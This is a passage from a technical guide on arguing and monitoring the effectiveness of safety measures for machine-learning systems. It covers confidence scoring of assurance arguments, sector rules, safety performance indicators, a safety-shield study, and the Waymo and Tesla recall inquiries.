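At deployment, AMLAS requires a log of the assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs. The team checks the actual platform against this log and runs integration tests against the expected outcomes in a test plan. In the stop sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely. The lost precision can make the detector worse, so the team repeats the verification on the car's hardware. The factory team should likewise repeat the monitor's verification on its deployment hardware, because small changes in the detector's internal values could move the monitor's alarm scores across the threshold. The deployment argument also has to cover monitoring throughout the system's life.

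These requirements help a team show that a component is good enough, but the verification template includes no comparison with a system that lacks the measure. AMLAS comes closer to such a comparison in its model learning stage, where the development log records why the team chose each training technique and what improvement the team observed. A comparison of results with and without the measure belongs in that log, and the effectiveness claim can refer to it.

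AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), proposes templates for generative models. They point out that a supplier may update a language model outside the operator's control. An operator who claims that a misuse filter works with a given model therefore needs a way to detect such updates, or a contract that prevents them.

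### Confidence scores for whole arguments

Some methods calculate a single confidence figure for the top claim from the assessors' confidence in each part. If the top claim requires every part to be true and the parts are independent, these methods multiply the parts' probabilities. A more cautious calculation adds up the probabilities that each part is false, as in the Bonferroni correction.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both to part of an argument that an AI model cannot help people carry out cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each. They consider this very hard to achieve when the components involve judgements about the future. In another fragment, the claim was that a dangerous system would be offline within a week. The estimates were 48% for detecting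 new attacks in time, 81% for revising the safety case in time and 56% for removing the system in time. Multiplying these gives about 22% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts leaves zero.

Scores are still useful. The 48% shows where the shutdown plan needs work, and a team can test how much faster detection would improve the result. Barrett and colleagues found that producing the estimates can improve a safety case even when the final number is hard to trust. Numbers also reveal disagreements hidden by vague wording. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on precise risk figures despite engineers' concerns about cold O-rings.

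Barrett and colleagues try to make the estimates more reproducible by using several language models in place of experts in a Delphi process, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. This may reduce the variation between panels, but consistent estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models make the same mistakes.

The choice of formula for combining confidence in sub-claims can affect the result more than the estimates do. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. They instead choose a formula based on how the sub-claims relate to each other. The results below are for three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

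| How the sub-claims relate | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must be true, with unknown dependence | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the concerns | 85% |
| Each covers the same concerns, and one adds nothing to another | 90% |
| Each covers the same concerns in an independent way | 99.7% |

An assessor who wrongly treats three tests as independent can therefore raise the figure from 90% to 99.7% without any new evidence. The method can also understate confidence. In one of the report's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, which the method multiplies by 90% confidence that they are sufficiently different. The result is 89.5%, lower than the confidence from testing alone, although a second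 favourable analysis shouldn't reduce confidence.

#### The missing premise

A more fundamental objection is that a score covers only the premises that someone wrote down. If assessors are 97% confident in each of four independent sub-claims, all of which must be true, multiplying gives an overall confidence of 88.5%. If the team then deletes the sub-claim about test data, the score rises to 91.3%, although the argument is worse. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this property of multiplication in 2024.

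The score is also too high when the team has overlooked a premise. If the argument also depends on the dummies being as hard to see as people, and the assessors would have only 80% confidence in that, the correct score is 71% instead of 88.5%. Cheng and colleagues, whose proof failed until they added a premise about labels, therefore treat such a score as at best an upper bound.

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 methods for scoring confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should establish that the argument is sound before they calculate a score, which answers much of this criticism. In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, assessors have high confidence in 19 of 20 sub-claims and very low confidence in the last, but most methods still give the main claim a high score. Bloomfield and Rushby would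 reject that argument before scoring it, because nobody would judge the weak sub-claim to be true. In another example, a claim has two sub-claims with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger sub-claim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each smaller part would deserve less confidence than the whole.

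But checking soundness first doesn't help if nobody has noticed that a premise is missing. Reviewers would judge the incomplete argument sound and give it a high score. A formal proof can reveal some missing premises, but it can't show that the dummies are realistic. So a score should never serve as the pass mark for an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute values have little significance.

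When a project needs a probability, they recommend putting it into the claim, as the factory team did with its limit of 0.75 per 1,000. Confidence in the argument can then help the team judge what happens if the argument is wrong:

overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the vehicle has 0.72 hazardous misses per 1,000 encounters if the argument is right, and 2 if the argument is wrong and the monitor doesn't help at all. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.78, which is above the target. The team would need almost 98% confidence to meet it. Nobody can estimate confidence in an argument so precisely, so the team should aim for a lower rate to leave some margin.

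### What the sector rules require

Some sector rules require a number, some require a rationale, and some require neither. None of the rules below specifies how much risk a given AI safety measure must remove.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a rationale, which is the effectiveness argument described earlier. ISO published the document in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster and with less agreement among its members than a full standard. The specification doesn't prescribe a detection probability, but a team may need numbers to make its argument convincing.

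ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, is more direct. Its 2019 edition requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control measure is in place and that it is effective, and to record the results. Suppose software that marks possible tumours displays a warning when an image is blurred. A screenshot can show that the warning exists, but the manufacturer also has to find out whether doctors respond to it. The standard also requires the manufacturer to check whether the measure creates new risks, such as doctors ignoring all warnings because there are too many. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

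The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, in March 2024. EASA expects applicants to define performance metrics and provide quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. These metrics and bounds describe the model, so an applicant still needs an argument that connects them to the hazard. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

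ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in functional safety across industries. It is a technical report, so it describes suitable properties and methods but contains no requirements. Citing it alone therefore doesn't show that a project has met any requirement on effectiveness. The TS 22440 series is meant to build on the report, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a numerical threshold. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk AI systems must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be acceptable. Providers choose the thresholds, so a threshold means little unless they derive it from the harm it is supposed to limit.

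Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a figure for the share of errors supervisors catch, but testing under Article 9 must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. A provider that demonstrates only a stop button has weak evidence of effective oversight.

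These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

| Rule | Number | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None prescribed | Argument that the measures are effective |
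| ISO 14971 | None prescribed | Recorded verification that each measure is effective |
| EASA concept paper | Performance metrics and generalisation bounds, with values from the applicant | Safety assessment and justification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | None required, as it is only informative |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Thresholds, with values from the provider | Judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |
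| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | Oversight must be effective and suit the risk |

A team that writes the factory claim in full and supports each part would have much of the material that any of these rules requires. If it started from a rule's minimum requirements instead, it could end up with a procedure, a threshold it chose itself, and no estimate of how much the measure helps.

### A reviewer's questions

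A reviewer can ask the following questions about any effectiveness claim. They can answer the first few from the claim alone but need the evidence for the later ones.

| Question | Common fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| Which result would show that the claim is false? | The claim says only that the measure "improves safety" |
| Which hazardous failure does the measure prevent? | The team counted all errors, most of them harmless |
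| What happens in the same system without the measure? | The baseline differs in other ways, such as a higher speed limit |
| Where does the target come from? | The team chose the threshold after seeing the results |
| Could the metric improve while the hazard grows? | An average hides a rare but dangerous condition |
| How many independent failures did the test contain? | Thousands of video frames show the same few people |
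| Who saw the test data, and when? | The developers adjusted the measure to the test cases |
| Would a useless measure have passed this test? | The evidence is a demonstration that almost always succeeds |
| What must happen after an alarm, and how often does it? | The team counted every flag as a prevented accident |
| How often does the measure intervene needlessly? | The monitor catches failures by rejecting most inputs |
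| What do the measures have in common? | The team multiplied miss rates as if the measures failed independently |
| Which versions and settings did the team test? | The figure belongs to an earlier model or threshold |
| What happens outside the stated conditions? | The claim leaves out the most dangerous encounters |
| Which unstated premise would the argument need? | A high confidence score covers an incomplete argument |
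| Who tried to prove the claim wrong, and what did they find? | The case contains only favourable evidence |

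## Checking that the claim still holds after deployment

An effectiveness claim that was true when an assessor accepted it can be false a year later. The factory claim lists the changes that make it lapse, but when one occurs, somebody has to notice it and decide which tests to repeat. The team can keep any evidence unaffected by the change.

| Change | Evidence the team can keep | Evidence it must collect again |
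|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Tests of brakes and bumper; observations of how people react | Misses, share of misses flagged, needless slowdowns |
| New conditions, such as dark workwear | Tests of brakes and bumper | Misses, flags and needless slowdowns in the new conditions |
| New camera | Tests of brakes and bumper | Everything calculated from images, and the timing of alarms |
| Worn brakes or heavier loads | Recordings of the test encounters | Braking tests, then a new count of misses |
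| People who rely on the vehicle to stop | Tests of detector, monitor and brakes, if people still approach as the dummies did | Number of encounters and share of people who step aside |

A retrained detector makes different errors, so the team has to measure the monitor's detection probability again. The team can save work by replaying the old test recordings, provided the developers have never seen them. But the vehicle in those recordings reacted to the old detector, so from the point where it slowed down, the images no longer show what the camera would have seen with the new detector.

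Worn brakes also increase the number of misses by the same detector on the same recordings, because the vehicle has to start braking earlier, which gives the detector less time to report a person.

Changes in the operating domain can be hard to spot because the equipment still works. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. A backup camera helps if the main one is faulty, but it wouldn't help here because both cameras would capture clear images of clothes the detector doesn't recognise.

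If workers come to rely more on the vehicle, the target needs to be stricter. This growing reliance is even harder to notice, because nobody issues a change notice when workers stop looking up as the vehicle approaches. The team therefore has to repeat its observations of people at fixed intervals.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect when a claim may no longer hold. An SPI is a measurable condition attached to a claim in the assurance case. If operating data show that the condition is not met, the claim is false or no longer adequately supported, even if nobody has been hurt. Ordinary performance figures, such as pallets moved per day, are not tied to a claim in this way.

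The factory team could attach an SPI to its claim that the monitor causes at most two needless slowdowns per operating hour. Suppose each vehicle runs 80 hours a week and normally has 1.5 alarms an hour, or 120 a week. The SPI could require every vehicle to stay between 80 and 160 alarms a week. More than 160 would contradict the claim, since nearly all alarms are needless. Fewer than 80 would suggest that something has changed, perhaps because a software update has disabled part of the monitor. If alarms occurred independently, chance would hardly ever take the count outside these limits. But real alarms cluster, for example on a morning when the lens is dirty, so the team should check the limits against several months of records.

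The alarm rate shows almost nothing about whether the monitor still catches missed people. A vehicle encounters about five people an hour and misses 2 in every 1,000, or one every 100 hours. Suppose the monitor's probability of detecting a miss falls from 78% to 40%. The monitor then raises about one fewer alarm every 260 hours, out of nearly 400 alarms in that time. No limit on the alarm rate could detect this drop, although unflagged misses have almost tripled.

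### Finding the misses that raised no alarm

To find those misses, the team has to look at recordings in which the monitor raised no alarm. The team should choose these recordings at random from all operating time rather than from the vehicle's own list of encounters, because that list omits anyone the detector never reported.

The second SPI could be that an audit of 10,000 encounters finds at most eight unflagged misses. The earlier test found 22 in 50,000, so an audit of an unchanged system would find 4.4 on average. The table shows how often the audit would find nine or more and so break the condition.

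| Unflagged misses per 1,000 encounters | Expected in the audit | Chance that the audit breaks the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (unchanged) | 4.4 | 4% |
| 0.88 (doubled) | 8.8 | 52% |
| 1.32 (tripled) | 13.2 | 91% |

A doubled rate exceeds the target of 0.75, yet the audit would miss it almost half the time. Lowering the permitted number from eight to six would raise the chance of detecting it to 77%, but about one in six audits of an unchanged system would then give a false alarm. Passing the audit therefore indicates that a large deterioration is unlikely, but it does not prove the original claim again.

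The audit is also slow. At five encounters an hour, 10,000 encounters take up 2,000 hours of video, about a year's work for one reviewer watching at normal speed.

A second sensor can reduce the amount of video that reviewers have to watch. Suppose the team fits each vehicle with a laser scanner that records objects in its path. Reviewers then watch only the moments when the scanner registered something that the detector did not report and the monitor did not flag. At the tested rate, the ten vehicles would have 88 unflagged misses in their 200,000 encounters a year. If the scanner registers 90% of the people missed, the team would find about 79 of these misses a year and would notice within a few months if the rate doubled.

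The scanner can also miss people, such as someone leaning into the path above its beam. A small random audit is still necessary to estimate how many people it fails to detect. If reviewers find ten unflagged misses in randomly chosen video and the scanner registered nine of them, a rough estimate is that it registers 90% of such misses.

The team should decide in advance what happens when an SPI crosses its limit. In the factory, the team could slow the vehicles to the bumper's safe speed of 0.3 metres per second until it has found the cause.

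### A safety shield with outdated values

Some safety measures rely on assumptions about the system every time they act. A safety shield, for example, checks each action that a learned controller proposes and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one it calculates to be safe. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the physical values in this calculation go out of date.

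They simulated a simple vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. A neural network, trained by trial and error, chose its driving force and rate of turn. The shield was designed to keep the vehicle farther from each obstacle than its braking distance:

braking distance = m·v² / (2F)

Here m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The researchers trained the controller with a mass of 1 and a maximum force of 2 for both braking and acceleration. They then varied both maximum forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. At each setting, five trained controllers drove 100 trips each.

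With the old values in the shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. According to the formula, if the braking force falls from 2 to 0.5, the vehicle needs four times the distance that the shield allows for. When the researchers gave the shield the correct values, the collisions disappeared at every setting.

When the brakes were weak, the correction reduced performance because the shield became more restrictive and overrode the controller more often. With strong brakes, the shield became less restrictive, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Retraining the controller afterwards improved results at high acceleration but made little difference in many other settings.

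Zero collisions in 500 trips would, by itself, show only that the collision rate is below about 0.6% per trip, at 95% confidence. The shield's calculation provides stronger support, as long as its model of the vehicle is correct. The researchers knew the new mass and braking force exactly in the simulation, but factory staff have to measure them, so a weekly test of stopping distance would make a useful safety performance indicator (SPI).

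Stolz and colleagues also found that the shield's intervention rate was a poor guide to performance. The rate rose for lighter vehicles and for those with stronger acceleration, even though these vehicles did their task about as well as before or better. Like the alarm rate in the factory, it can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

### Waymo's software recall over school buses

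Comparisons are rarely this clean in real fleets. In August 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, released software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. After the release, some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking a school bus, and the car drove on. The earlier evidence about the feature no longer applied, even though the feature itself had not changed.

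Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. In the filing, Waymo claims only that the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus. The public could easily take this as a broader claim that the cars would now wait. The filing includes no failure rate for either claim.

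The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count of the times Waymo vehicles illegally passed its school buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's letter, which lists 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked Waymo about the district's letter on 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By mid-January the district's total had reached 24, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

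| Period | Violations added to Austin's count | Software in the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the school year to 5 November | 14 | Without the fix |
| 5 November to the district's letter, sent by 24 November | 5 | Mixed until 17 November |
| From the letter to mid-January | 5 | With the fix, if the violations were recent |

The last row contradicts the broader claim but is weak evidence of how much the fix helped. Given chance variation alone, a count of five events is consistent with an underlying average of about 2 to 12 over the same period. The period also included the winter holidays, so it may not have been typical.

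At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo's narrow claim about the software could still be true, but the hazard remained because the system also included a person who could give the wrong answer.

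On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, for 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March. The query was a month old in early December, and opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

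The statement "most incidents came after the fix" can make a fix look ineffective even if incidents became less frequent, because it compares periods of different lengths. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those two months and 18 in the nine school months that followed. Nearly two thirds of the incidents would have happened after the fix, although the monthly average would have fallen from five to two.

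Even a monthly rate needs correcting for exposure, which is how often the cars had a chance to fail. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, but a car on night-time airport trips covers many miles without meeting a school bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for a better denominator, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The mix of vehicles matters too. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that NHTSA's query covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. Incidents in this group would fall if other vehicles took over its routes, even if the software had not improved.

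Reporting can also change the count. The bus in the January case had cameras that record passing vehicles, and districts with such buses will document violations that others would miss. Publicity may also lead more people to check their recordings, so NHTSA asked how Waymo had learned of each incident. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but not every violation leads to a citation, and schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

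The release that contained the fix also included other improvements for school buses, and Waymo tested its software on the Austin district's buses that December. If violations did stop in March, later changes may be the reason. Waymo could isolate the effect of the original fix by replaying recorded bus encounters with and without it, though a replay would not show how a remote assistant would answer.

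### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall with a five-part remedy that included larger warnings, stricter attention checks and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The implied claim was that these changes would reduce misuse sufficiently.

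On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) estimates that the query covers 2,031,220 vehicles. By then the agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, sorts them by type: nine cars hit something in their path, six lost grip or spun, and five crashed after the driver unintentionally cancelled the automatic steering while cruise control stayed on.

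The agency had also tested the remedy. With the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between the old and updated software in when driver warnings began. One part of the remedy, a setting meant to make it obvious that automatic steering had switched off, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again. If 10% of drivers used such a setting and it prevented 80% of the relevant crashes among them, it would prevent only about 8% of those crashes overall, assuming those drivers had an average risk. Fortune (2024) quotes Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who led the drafting of UL 4600, doubting that much analysis had gone into the remedy.

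These documents record the state of the inquiry in spring 2024. They show that crashes continued but contain no conclusion about whether the remedy worked. Twenty crashes could mean that the crash rate fell or rose, depending on how far the cars had driven on Autopilot. Suppose the rate before the recall was 5 per 100 million miles and the remedied cars had covered 500 million miles. The new rate would be 4, but the 95% interval would run from about 2.4 to 6.2, so the rate could have halved or increased.

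In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed for a proper comparison: weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the remedy, along with mileage driven without Autopilot. The mileage without Autopilot matters because suspending inattentive drivers from Autopilot removes them from its statistics. Crashes per Autopilot mile could then fall even if the same people crashed while driving manually.

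The letter also asked how Tesla finds out about crashes and whether its search methods had changed, since a better search could find more crashes and make the remedy look less effective. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and certain collisions in turn lanes, so a fall in those crashes after the recall would not show that the new warnings had worked. NHTSA asked Tesla for the expected and actual crash reduction from each update, and for any prediction of how effective each part of the remedy would be.

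Comparing cars with and without the remedy in the same weeks would remove many of these differences, but owners who install updates promptly may also drive more carefully. A manufacturer could address this by updating cars in a random order. It would still need about 70 crashes in total, across two groups with equal mileage, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved crash rate. That is too many to wait for when a fix is available. Manufacturers therefore need to test most of a remedy's effect before release, then monitor more frequent events that precede crashes, such as drivers failing to respond to warnings.
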